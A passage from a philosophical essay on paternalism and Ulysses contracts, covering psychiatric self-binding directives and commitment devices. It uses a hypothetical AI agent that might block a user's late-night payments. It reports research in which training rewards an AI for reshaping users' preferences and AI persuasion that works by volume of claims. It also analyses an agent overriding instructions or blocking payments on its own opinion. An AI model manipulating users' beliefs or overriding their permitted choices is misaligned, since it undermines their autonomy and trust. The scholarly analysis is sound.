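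The comparison fails when one of the futures is death. In Arneson's example, Tom wants to kill himself over a disappointment he knows he would get over. If somebody stops him, he will probably be grateful, but if nobody does, he won't be alive to regret it. His expected gratitude may be a sign of how much good life would do him, but that appeals to his welfare, so stopping him on those grounds is still hard paternalism.

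### When later preferences set the score

Developers train AI systems by scoring some behavior higher than other behavior. If the score depends on what people think afterwards, a system can raise it by serving their preferences or by changing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Standard models score everything the AI does by one fixed set of the person's preferences. In their model, the preferences can change from one step to the next, including as a result of the AI's actions.

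In one example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first and scores a showing at −100. After a single showing, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each later showing at +100. Suppose there are three steps and leaving Bob alone scores zero.

| Preferences that set the score | Show him theories at all three steps | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
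| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 |

An AI that scores itself by Bob's preferences at each step takes an initial loss and recovers it by the third step. If it instead scores itself by his final preferences, there is no loss, because the converted Bob approves even of the showing that converted him, and influencing him improves its score after a single step. Carroll and colleagues call this a "carte blanche" for influence. It is a numerical version of the brainwashing objection. The AI doesn't have to want to manipulate anyone, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

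They argue that the usual method of training chatbots resembles the bottom row. People compare the chatbot's answers after reading them, and by then the answers may have flattered or persuaded the reader. Sharma and colleagues found a related weakness in a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. Such programs often supply the scores used in training. This one was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort the user's beliefs or choices.

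Using Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but it isn't a general solution. If he were a conspiracy theorist when the scoring began, the AI would have a reason to keep him one, even if he later started to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also describe a case that has the same mathematical structure but can seem benign. An AI personal trainer nudges a tired person into a more energetic state, in which the person wants the nudges. The scores alone therefore aren't enough to tell which influence is legitimate.

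They compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count and found that each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be much use. One of the cautious rules lets the AI act only in ways that every version of the person it could bring about would find at least as good as having no AI. This rule resembles the comparison of both futures but adds the present self. It gives the right result for reckless Mara, since her objection at 3 a.m. prevents the block. But it also gives manic Mara a veto, so an agent that followed it could not protect her during an episode.

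### How much an AI can change people's minds

AI systems can change people's views in conversation, though Bob's instant conversion is artificial. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for them and competed for prizes. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

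The AI seems to have won because it made so many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

These results make Chwang's test inadequate for an AI. If an agent sends Mara 37 claims in favor of the block, she reads them and thinks about them, so the agent hasn't bypassed her rational processes as a brainwasher would. But her approval may still depend more on the number of claims than on whether they were true.

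Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Approval that an agent wins by argument could also mostly disappear within months.

Hidden persuasion is much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Four in ten of those assigned to hidden persuasion never encountered the topic, and the others saw only brief mentions of it. The hidden persuasion group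 also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

This eases the worry that an agent might quietly prepare Mara to welcome its interventions, but it is less reassuring about what happens after a block, because Mara will certainly bring the subject up. Velez and colleagues also ran a test closer to her situation, in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It gave some of them a favorable picture of social media and others a balanced one. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. People may be harder to persuade about their own savings than about social media, but neither team tested that.

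Even a moderate effect could decide whether a policy of blocking payments appears to have users' support. Suppose 40 of every 100 customers would approve of a block if nobody argued for it. If the agent defends the block in conversation and this adds 21 points, a majority of 61 will approve when the company surveys them, even though the block itself is no better.

A company that wanted independent approval would have someone other than the agent ask blocked customers for it several months later, without defending the block. It would also ask customers whose similar payments went through. If most people in both groups were content with the outcome, their answers would show only that people come to accept what happened to them. If the blocked customers were glad and the others regretted their payments, the company would have good evidence that such payments tend to go badly, and should warn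 people about them. Mara could still be an exception. But if she has told an independent interviewer that she was glad of three earlier blocks, the agent can remind her of that at 3 a.m., and ask her at a calmer time whether she would like to set a limit herself.

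## Ulysses contracts and the conflict between earlier and later wishes

Suppose Mara does set a limit in March, when she is well. She tells her agent never to send more than 1,000 pounds between midnight and 7 a.m., and to ignore her if she says otherwise during those hours. At 3 a.m. one night in June, she orders the 40,000-pound transfer and says she has changed her mind about the limit.

In a Ulysses contract, a person authorises others in advance to override her later wishes. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus (Ulysses to the Romans) wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him however much he begs. When he hears the song, he struggles to get free but stays tied as the ship sails past.

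Mara has actually consented to her limit, so an agent that enforces it doesn't have to guess what an improved Mara would say or predict how she will feel at the weekend. But she now objects, and people can normally withdraw consent. If a patient agrees to an operation on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, the surgeon no longer has permission to operate. The agent therefore needs Mara's permission to block the payment, and it also needs her to have given up the power to withdraw that permission.

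Promises raise the same problem. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) observed that most of us think a person of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. Ulysses' sailors promised to keep him tied up, and he is now begging them to let him go. They may refuse if the song has clouded his judgement, as Parfit thought it had. Otherwise they would have to show that he is no longer the man they made the promise to, or that a person of sound mind can give up the power to release others from their promises.

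### Preferences that reverse

Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), defined self-binding roughly as making one decision now so that one is more likely to carry out another later. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), distinguished this from ordinary planning. Someone who expects to want to watch a late film usually books a hotel room with a television, but someone who wants to frustrate that desire asks for a room without one.

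Economists can describe this behavior with a model. Suppose Mara can have a reward worth 10 on day 1 or one worth 15 on day 2. She has a present bias of 0.5, which means she counts any delayed reward at half its value, however long the delay.

| When she decides | Value of 10 on day 1 | Value of 15 on day 2 | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | 15 on day 2 |
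| Day 1 | 10 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | 10 on day 1 |

If Mara can act on day 0 to make the smaller reward unavailable, she gains 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 by her ranking that day, so it is worth giving up as much as 2.5 to do this. By her ranking on day 1, she loses 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 from the same arrangement.

Impatience alone doesn't cause the reversal. If Mara halved the value of a reward for every day she had to wait, she would value the two rewards at 5 and 3.75 on day 0, and at 10 and 7.5 on day 1. She would prefer the smaller reward on both days and would have no reason to bind herself.

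The model describes what Mara prefers on each day but doesn't establish which preference should have authority. The day 0 ranking may look correct because 15 is more than 10 and she is judging both rewards from a distance, but treating it as correct assumes that the pull of an immediate reward is a mistake, which the model doesn't show.

Schelling noticed how easily an observer takes sides between a person's conflicting wishes. He thought that someone setting an alarm clock fully appreciates how unpleasant getting up will be, but noted that he was not in bed when he said so. He made the same point about an old film of *Moby Dick*, in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab understands what is happening and begs them to stop. Schelling first thought the case was easy, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors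 afterwards. He came to doubt that this proved anything, since he faced no pain himself when he sided with the Ahab who wanted to live.

Typically one of the two selves plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, who thinks only about the present episode. Elster took this as a reason to regard the planner as authentic. This works for most smokers, but Schelling warned that the wrong self might act first. A manic Mara could also plan ahead, by telling her agent at 3 a.m. to ignore the timid woman who will wake up tomorrow. Schelling also thought both selves might be authentic, in which case we have to decide how to treat them fairly.

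The later self may also know something that the earlier one didn't. If Ahab had signed a contract before his injury, he could object that he had not yet felt a hot iron when he signed. This objection is much weaker if the signer had already been through the experience, so a Ulysses contract has more authority when its author has experienced both the danger and the remedy.

### When the later self lacks capacity

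*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including his bed. When he is well, he asks that compulsory treatment start as soon as the next episode does. He has listed the warning signs, among them fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing" and talk about philosophical questions. He hates compulsory treatment but thinks it has always come too late.

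Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. If P lacks this capacity, his refusal does not withdraw his earlier consent, because withdrawing it is also a decision about treatment. Feinberg's soft paternalism would allow doctors to protect him even if he had signed nothing, but the contract shows them which protection he wants.

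In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), Ronald Dworkin asked why an earlier decision should count against a present wish. He imagined a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document telling doctors not to give him a blood transfusion, even if he later weakens and asks for one. After an accident, the man pleads for blood. Dworkin thought the doctors should give it to him if he is of sound mind.

One possible explanation is that the document was only evidence of what the man would want, and his plea is better evidence. Another is that his plea may be a new decision by someone entitled to make one. These explanations give different results if the accident has also left him temporarily deranged and he still wants the blood. If the document was only evidence, the doctors should give him the blood. If a new decision is needed, they shouldn't, because he can't currently make one that cancels the earlier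 decision.

Dworkin accepted the second explanation, at least if the man would recover and be appalled to learn that he had received blood. He denied that the expected regret was what mattered. If the man asked for blood while sane, Dworkin would give it to him even if the man were certain to be appalled the next day. Dworkin called the authority of these earlier decisions precedent autonomy. On this view, Mara's limit still binds her agent if she is manic and lacks capacity in June, but not if she is thinking clearly.

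P wants more than this, since he asks for treatment "even if I seem to still have some control". Gergel and Owen would let a directive take effect only once P lacks capacity, though they would use his list of signs as evidence when judging whether he does. If P still has capacity when he starts talking about philosophy, his doctors must either wait longer than he wanted or override a competent refusal.

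### The contented dementia patient

Precedent autonomy is harder to accept when the person who made the decision will never recover. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel in seemingly random order. A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment in the event of dementia.

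Dworkin thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives as a whole by their own values. Margo may have cared deeply about how her life ended, and on this view treating her would override a decision she was entitled to make. If we instead respect people's choices because they usually know what is good for them, her directive is weak, since she signed it without knowing what her life with dementia would be like.

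Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives. Dworkin held that people with serious dementia can no longer form what he called critical interests, meaning interests in living by their values rather than just having pleasant experiences. He thought the critical interests Margo formed while competent still counted, and this was part of his case for following her directive. Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argued that a person can value something without having a view of her life as a whole, so some of these patients can still form critical interests and keep some capacity for autonomy. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends a more modest right to make present choices, based on the sense of liberty that choosing gives.

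Jaworska's reply applies only to patients who can still value things, but Dresser's applies even if Margo can't. Dementia may take away Margo's authority to cancel the directive, but she still has an interest in being alive to paint tomorrow. P's directive protects a man who will recover and have to live in an empty flat, whereas the woman who signed Margo's directive will never return to benefit from it. Dworkin could answer that people have an interest in how their lives end even if they aren't aware of it, much as they have an interest in their reputation after death. That interest is real, but it seems too weak to justify letting a happy woman die of a treatable illness. It would count for more if Margo were frightened and in pain for most of the day.

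### When the later self is tempted but has capacity

Now suppose Mara is well in June and finds her friend's offer hard to resist. Parfit thought someone who has promised never to give you cigarettes may refuse when you beg for them, because addiction clouds your judgement. But a craving doesn't always remove capacity. Feinberg thought people with weak wills may still be choosing voluntarily, and Ronald Dworkin thought respect for autonomy includes letting people smoke even if they would prefer not to. If Mara has capacity, her agent can hold her to the limit only if she has waived her right to lift it.

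People often give up the power to change their minds. A borrower, for example, must repay a loan even if she comes to regret it. Schelling found it striking that the law enforces promises to other people but not promises to oneself. If a man checks into a weight-loss resort and asks the staff to keep him there, they still have to let him leave when he demands it. Schelling imagined contracts that would let a clinic hold a smoker for thirty days. If the smoker screamed to get out, an inspector would check that his only reason was wanting a cigarette.

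Schelling saw several dangers in such contracts. The smoker might learn that he was dying of something else, and so have little reason not to smoke. People might also sign under pressure. A Los Angeles judge had offered probation to a woman convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilized, and Schelling feared that employers and spouses would demand binding promises once these were available. He favored cautious experiments with safeguards.

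Debts also differ from Mara's limit because the lender hands over money in return for the borrower's promise. Nobody has given Mara anything in return for her limit, and lifting it wrongs nobody. The reason to enforce it has to be her own interest in making plans that last through a bad night. That is a good reason for a short restriction, since a limit she can remove with one sentence at 3 a.m. protects her very little, but not for a permanent one.

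Mara could meet both concerns by agreeing in March that she can cancel the limit whenever she likes, with two days' notice. She then gives up only the power to cancel it at once. She may miss her friend's offer, which closes at eight, but she accepted that kind of loss when she chose the notice period. If she still wants to invest two days later, the agent must pay.

### Standing and Lawlor's case for psychiatric contracts

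In *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, Standing and Lawlor (2019) defend contracts for patients who may still pass a capacity test. People with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or addiction can go through a stage that Standing and Lawlor call spiralling, in which warning signs appear but a full relapse hasn't begun. In one of their examples, Lucy, a microbiology professor with schizophrenia, periodically feels so well that she stops taking her medication. She then grows distrustful, hears voices, disappears and lives on the streets until the police take her to hospital. Early treatment could prevent this, but she may still be competent to refuse it at that stage.

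Standing and Lawlor give four arguments for honouring a contract that Lucy signed while well:

1. Competence comes in degrees, so Lucy may pass the test on both occasions and still have been more competent when she signed.
2. The contract protects what matters most to her.
3. The restriction is temporary and she can cancel the contract once she is stable, so enforcing it is soft paternalism.
4. A doctor who has a duty to care for her and ignores the contract may wrong her as seriously as one who actively harms her.

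Standing and Lawlor support the claim that competence comes in degrees by pointing out that people become more competent at the guitar as they practise. Doctors could compare Lucy's competence when she signed the contract with her competence when she refuses, or require more competence than usual from a patient who wants to depart from her contract. Comparison alone would justify too much, because most people think more clearly at ten in the morning than at midnight, and that doesn't let their morning decisions overrule their later ones. Raising the standard is more plausible because Lucy asked for the protection after earlier relapses. But the higher standard then depends on her contract, so we still have to decide whether she could sign away her right to refuse.

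To show that their view is soft paternalism, Standing and Lawlor imagine a modern Ulysses on a ship with an autopilot. Only a controller on shore can release him from the mast. He explains calmly over the radio that he knows everyone who has tried to reach the Sirens has died, but he wants to be the first to succeed and can't think of a better death. He could pass a competence test. Standing and Lawlor think the controller should still keep him tied up until the song has faded, and then let him go back if he wants to.

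This is a convincing argument for delay, partly because we know from the story that the song has enchanted him. Lucy's doctors have to infer that she is spiralling, and they want to do more than wait. Medication may also change the state of mind in which she later judges what they did. Feinberg would let them hold her briefly to find out whether her refusal is voluntary enough, but would require them to stop if they find that it is.

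In their argument about harm, Standing and Lawlor compare a father who smothers his baby with one who lets the baby starve. They think that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, but that a father's duty to feed his child makes the two equally bad. A doctor who has agreed to protect Lucy has a similar duty. They concede that this argument alone doesn't settle whether to treat her, because treating her by force could be just as wrong as not treating her, so they rely on their other arguments to decide.

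Standing and Lawlor also need a way to recognise a real change of mind. They imagine a patient called Jack who either makes an appointment to cancel his contract, or stops taking his medication and objects only after the police have arrested him. The appointment is much better evidence that he has reconsidered. But people often put off cancelling arrangements they no longer want, so Jack may no longer support a contract he hasn't cancelled. Standing and Lawlor accept a small risk of treating someone who has truly changed his mind. To reduce it, they would allow contracts only for people who have relapsed before, and only for treatments that have already worked for them. Patients would also set a time limit, say how much force they would accept, and review the terms often.

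### Two cases where the contracts fit badly

Patients with borderline personality disorder have rapidly changing emotions and repeated crises, often with self-harm. In Stockholm, some of them go to emergency units and ask for compulsory admission because they don't trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) argue in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* that doctors should refuse.

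Their main reason is that these patients generally remain competent during a crisis. If a patient demands to leave the next day, doctors must therefore respect her decision, and detaining her is probably hard paternalism even though she asked for it earlier. Lundahl and colleagues also reject the claim that only her earlier wish was authentic. People change their minds, and a destructive impulse can be as much a person's own as a prudent plan. They suspect that doctors call the safer wish authentic because they prefer its consequences.

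Their other reason is that detention may not help. They found no evidence that hospital admission protects these patients from suicide, and clinical guidelines warn that taking over decisions can weaken a patient's ability to cope with later crises. Detention may also teach the patient that threatening suicide is the way to get help. Lundahl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a very short detention, such as one night, has all these effects.

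Lundahl and colleagues disagree with Standing and Lawlor less than the titles of their papers suggest. Lundahl and colleagues accept that Ulysses contracts may be suitable for mania, in which patients lose capacity, while Standing and Lawlor would allow only treatments the patient has already found effective. The two groups still disagree about patients whose competence has declined but not disappeared. Lundahl and colleagues would treat a patient with slightly reduced competence as competent, whether or not she had signed a contract.

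The other poor fit is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. Pig organs can carry viruses, so some writers have proposed that recipients give up the right to withdraw from lifelong monitoring. Joachim Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, replies that a Ulysses contract is meant for an expected period of impaired judgement, and these patients don't expect one. A recipient who wants to withdraw after five years may be thinking as clearly as when she agreed to the monitoring.

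Denner adds that the contract would be unnecessary, because recipients need medical supervision for life and would die if they gave it up. This is less convincing for kidneys, since a patient whose pig kidney fails can have it removed and return to dialysis. She might then have little medical reason to continue the monitoring. If she could still infect others, only Mill's principle of preventing harm to others could justify requiring her to continue, and that principle doesn't depend on her having signed the contract.

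### When the person's values have changed

Parfit illustrated such a change with a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks to revoke it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

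In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. He isn't ill, drunk or tempted by a passing impulse, so she can't say his judgement is impaired. Parfit thought she might still reasonably feel bound. On his view, a person's identity over time consists largely of connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. If these connections have become weak enough, she may regard the man in front of her as a later self of the man she married. The young man she made the promise to can't release her from it because, in this sense, he no longer exists.

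In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) pointed out that this reasoning also undermines the original arrangement. Parfit thought a promise could bind only the self who made it. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man was trying to give away somebody else's inheritance. The wife has probably changed over twenty years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. Beck added that if the husband's change resembled death, she would be his widow and not the wife whose consent the document requires. The husband has also kept many of his memories and traits, which should give him at least some power to release her.

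Beck's objection leaves the earlier self with little authority. If the two men are the same person, the older one can release his wife from her promise, and if they aren't, the younger one had no right to bind him. Parfit could say they are partly the same person, but then the older man has part of the power to release her, and it isn't clear why the younger man's part should count for more.

The wife refuses for the sake of the peasants and out of loyalty to the young man, so her refusal isn't paternalistic. Suppose instead that Mara, at 30, forbids her agent to let her invest in a friend's business, because she thinks financial independence is the most important thing in life. At 50, after years of thought, she cares more about her friends and wants to invest in one of their businesses. If the agent holds her to the old rule for her own good, it overrides a considered choice because of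 values she no longer has.

A two-day notice period helps to distinguish Mara's change of values from temptation, because a passing impulse will often fade in that time and her new values won't. A delay this short can't rule out mania, though.

### What the signature changes

The right at stake partly determines whether a signed contract can justify overriding a competent refusal. People can commit their money in advance, but they keep the right to refuse what others do to their bodies. A competent patient can withdraw consent to an operation she agreed to yesterday, even if she promised not to. Lucy can therefore ask her doctors to treat her early, but forcing medication on her while she is competent remains hard paternalism. Her contract makes forced treatment easier to defend, since it shows that she has experienced both the illness and the treatment and thought the intrusion worthwhile.

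| Case | Classification |
|---|---|
| Doctors treat P, as he asked, while he is manic and lacks capacity | Soft paternalism |
| Doctors briefly hold Lucy to assess whether she has capacity | Soft paternalism |
| The agent keeps to Mara's limit during the notice period she chose | Waiver of a right |
| Doctors let Margo die because of her directive | Waiver of a right, which her present good may outweigh |
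| Doctors medicate Lucy by force after finding her competent | Hard paternalism, with her request in its favor |
| Doctors detain a competent patient with borderline personality disorder | Hard paternalism, with doubtful benefits |
| The agent holds Mara at 50 to the values she had at 30 | Hard paternalism |

An agent could also use a valid waiver as a pretext. Suppose it blocks Mara's payment to the restaurant, citing her night-time limit, but would have let her put the same sum into a savings bond at the same hour. It is then enforcing its own opinion of the restaurant rather than her instruction, which requires it to block both payments.

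## Ulysses contracts in psychiatry, money and AI products

Psychiatrists call a patient's Ulysses contract a self-binding directive. Ethicists and lawyers have debated these documents since the 1970s, but for decades hardly anyone asked the people who might sign them for their views.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to 20,134 people in 2017. Of the 932 respondents who reported a clinical diagnosis, 77% thought it was a good idea for people to ask that others respect their care plan "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness", 10% thought it wasn't, and 13% were undecided.

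Of these respondents, 565 also gave reasons that the researchers could classify, and many gave more than one.

| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking when ill is still valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as lower suicide risk | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Problems with writing or using the document | 14% | 97% | 51% |
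| Threat to rights or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

Supporters talked much more about how illness changes their decisions than about the harm it does. Some opponents disagreed with them about the illness itself. One enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and expected psychiatrists to see only the damage. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. A third had a controlling family and feared what they might do with a permanent commitment.

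Only about 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the questionnaire or a version for carers, and those who like planning for a crisis were probably more likely to respond. The question also began with the statement that some people think such a document is a good idea, and it didn't mention hospital or force. The 77% may therefore overstate how many people with bipolar disorder would sign up for compulsory treatment. But many clearly would, and among those who gave reasons, supporters were more likely than opponents to have experience of compulsory detention (36% compared with 25%).

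Most respondents seemed to assume that patients would already have lost the capacity to decide when doctors stepped in. Only 12 worried about making sure that they had. The survey is good evidence of support for treating someone like P, the former electrician, once mania has taken away his capacity, but much weaker evidence of support for treating Lucy, the professor in Standing and Lawlor's example, while she is still competent.

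*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compared studies of patients, professionals and others involved in their care in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. People in all three countries thought directives could give patients more control and get them treated earlier, before they lost their savings or relationships during an episode. A directive could also prevent compulsory treatment, because relatives could show it to a patient and persuade her to go to hospital voluntarily.

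Their worries were mostly practical. Hospitals might not know that a directive existed, relatives might pressure the person writing it, and the instructions might be unclear. Few people raised the philosophers' worry that the earlier and later selves might be different people.

### Jessica's directive

*Ulysses looks back* (2026), by Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, is the first published case report of a directive in use. It describes a British woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, whom the researchers call Jessica. She was about to start a new job and feared losing it if she had another manic episode. In her directive, she listed her warning signs, including heavy spending, sleeplessness and inviting random people into her life, and stated that she needed to be in hospital if she became psychotically manic.

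When she relapsed, she supported the document at first, but as her symptoms got worse she rejected it, saying she had written it while depressed. The objection was plausible because her psychiatrist had postponed a drafting meeting after finding her in a very low mood. But the finished document included a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity and a note in her own words that her thinking had cleared. Her doctors could check her objection against these records and did not find it hard to resolve.

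Jessica was eventually detained. Almost a year later, when she had recovered, she said professionals should follow the wishes she had expressed when well, and she kept the self-binding part of her document. But she asked that police attend future assessments only if necessary, because their presence had frightened her and affected her children.

Her approval is better evidence than ordinary gratitude after treatment because she had said the same thing before the episode, so the treatment can't have produced her view. But she is one patient, and the researchers chose her case partly because she was willing to publish it. It is also unclear how much difference the document made. She dealt with at least 13 professionals during the crisis, and only two used the document in planning her treatment, both psychiatrists from a team with links to the research project.

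English law doesn't oblige anyone to follow such a document. Two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that detention is necessary, and Jessica's directive could only inform their decision.

### How Dutch law activates and reviews a directive

The Netherlands has had special rules for self-binding directives since 2008, and replaced them with a new version in 2020. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, and Scholten's group describe how these work:

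1. A patient aged at least 16 writes the directive with the professional treating her, and an independent doctor confirms that she has capacity.
2. The directive states when compulsory treatment should begin, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. It also has an expiry date and names someone to contact.
3. If the stated circumstances arise, an independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge decides whether to authorise treatment.
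4. The patient can change or cancel the directive only by meeting the conditions for making one, including the capacity check.

The last rule stops a manic patient from cancelling the document with one sentence, but she can still cancel it if an independent doctor finds that she has capacity.

Germany has no formal requirements for cancelling an advance directive. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense there, because German directives let patients refuse treatment even at great risk to themselves, and a patient who cancels one is accepting care. German patients can't order doctors to treat them by force under conditions they have set themselves.

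The main weakness of the Dutch procedure is that authorisation can take more than four weeks, while some patients relapse within days. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven patients with directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023). A nurse practitioner described a case in which authorisation took longer than the three days it should have taken, even though everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once. In another case, the team that knew about a patient's directive reached her ward a week after she arrived.

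People also disagreed about when a directive applied. One patient's directive allowed for a bit of excitement, but she found it hard to tell that from the start of mania. Another patient's sister called to say that the patient was getting ill. The professionals replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

Few Dutch patients have directives, so the study could include only a small number, and probably few of them disliked the idea. Van Melle and colleagues support a faster procedure in which the patient's psychiatrist and the person she has chosen apply together, and a judge hears her and decides within 24 hours. A draft amendment would go further by shortening the court procedure and also allowing temporary compulsory treatment before the judge has ruled, according to its explanatory memorandum (*Memorie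 van toelichting*). That would help patients who relapse quickly, but a patient whose doctors had misread the signs would be heard only after treatment had begun.

The judge can't order treatment on the patient's signature alone. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, explain that for compulsory care in general, the judge must find that the patient has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm, and that the treatment is proportionate and a last resort. One psychiatrist told van Melle's team that a directive was valuable because it let his patient set an earlier threshold for treatment. If courts insisted on the usual level of danger, a directive would record the patient's preferences without getting her treated any earlier.

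In Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages*, Matthé Scholten says the patient, a relative and the doctor should meet after the treatment has ended to discuss whether it followed the patient's wishes, and change the directive if it didn't.

### Savings accounts and smoking contracts

Economists can test self-binding more rigorously, because they can offer a commitment device to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who got no offer. A commitment device is anything a person uses to make one of her own future options less attractive or unavailable.

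In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested a savings account at a bank in the Philippines. Customers couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen, and the account paid no extra interest. The bank made exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Of the 710 customers offered the account, 202 opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among all customers offered the account than in the control group.

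*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, 2010) tested a harsher contract, also in the Philippines. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Smokers who were offered the contract were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't, and a surprise test after a year found a similar difference.

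In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John studied Filipino savers who promised to pay regular instalments and chose their own penalty for missing them. Offering this contract increased savings on average, but 55% of those who signed broke it.

| For every 100 people offered the contract | Signed | Average effect | Signed but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | 28 | Savings grew much faster | About half made no deposit after the first, but paid no penalty |
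| Smoking contract | 11 | 3 more passed the test | About 7 lost their deposits |
| Instalment contract | 27 | Savings rose | About 15 broke the contract and owed a penalty |

The smoking contract may still have been worth offering, since quitting is worth far more than a lost deposit. But the people who lost their deposits were not the ones who benefited, and Mara can't tell from an average improvement which group she would be in.

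The model from the previous section shows how someone can sign a contract that only harms her. Mara can take a reward worth 10 on one day or wait for one worth 15 the next day. Her present-bias factor of 0.5 will make the later reward feel like 7.5 when she chooses, but she underestimates her bias and plans as if the factor were 0.6. She therefore expects the later reward to feel like 9, and a penalty of 2 for taking the early reward looks sufficient because it would leave her with only 8. When the day comes, the later reward feels like only 7.5, so she takes the early one and pays the penalty.

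A penalty of 3 would have worked, since 7 is less than 7.5. If Mara had thought she had no bias, she would have seen no need for a contract, so she would not have lost anything by signing one. The people at greatest risk know they have a weakness but underestimate it. John's results fit this explanation. Savers who seemed fully aware of their weakness were less likely to sign, perhaps because they realised the contract was too weak for them.

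### Whether people know their own weakness

Ashraf and colleagues found some evidence that commitment is chosen by the people it is meant to help. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open the locked account. More recent experiments are less encouraging.

Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered gym members contracts that penalised them for going too rarely. Many signed, and they exercised more. The researchers also offered contracts that penalised people for going too often, and about half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. It is hard to see how both could remedy the same person's lack of willpower. Some people may have signed because they were confused or felt they should say yes. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave participants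 information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020), Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger let people order groceries in advance and change the order on delivery. Those who changed their orders more were less likely to want a commitment that would have prevented the changes.

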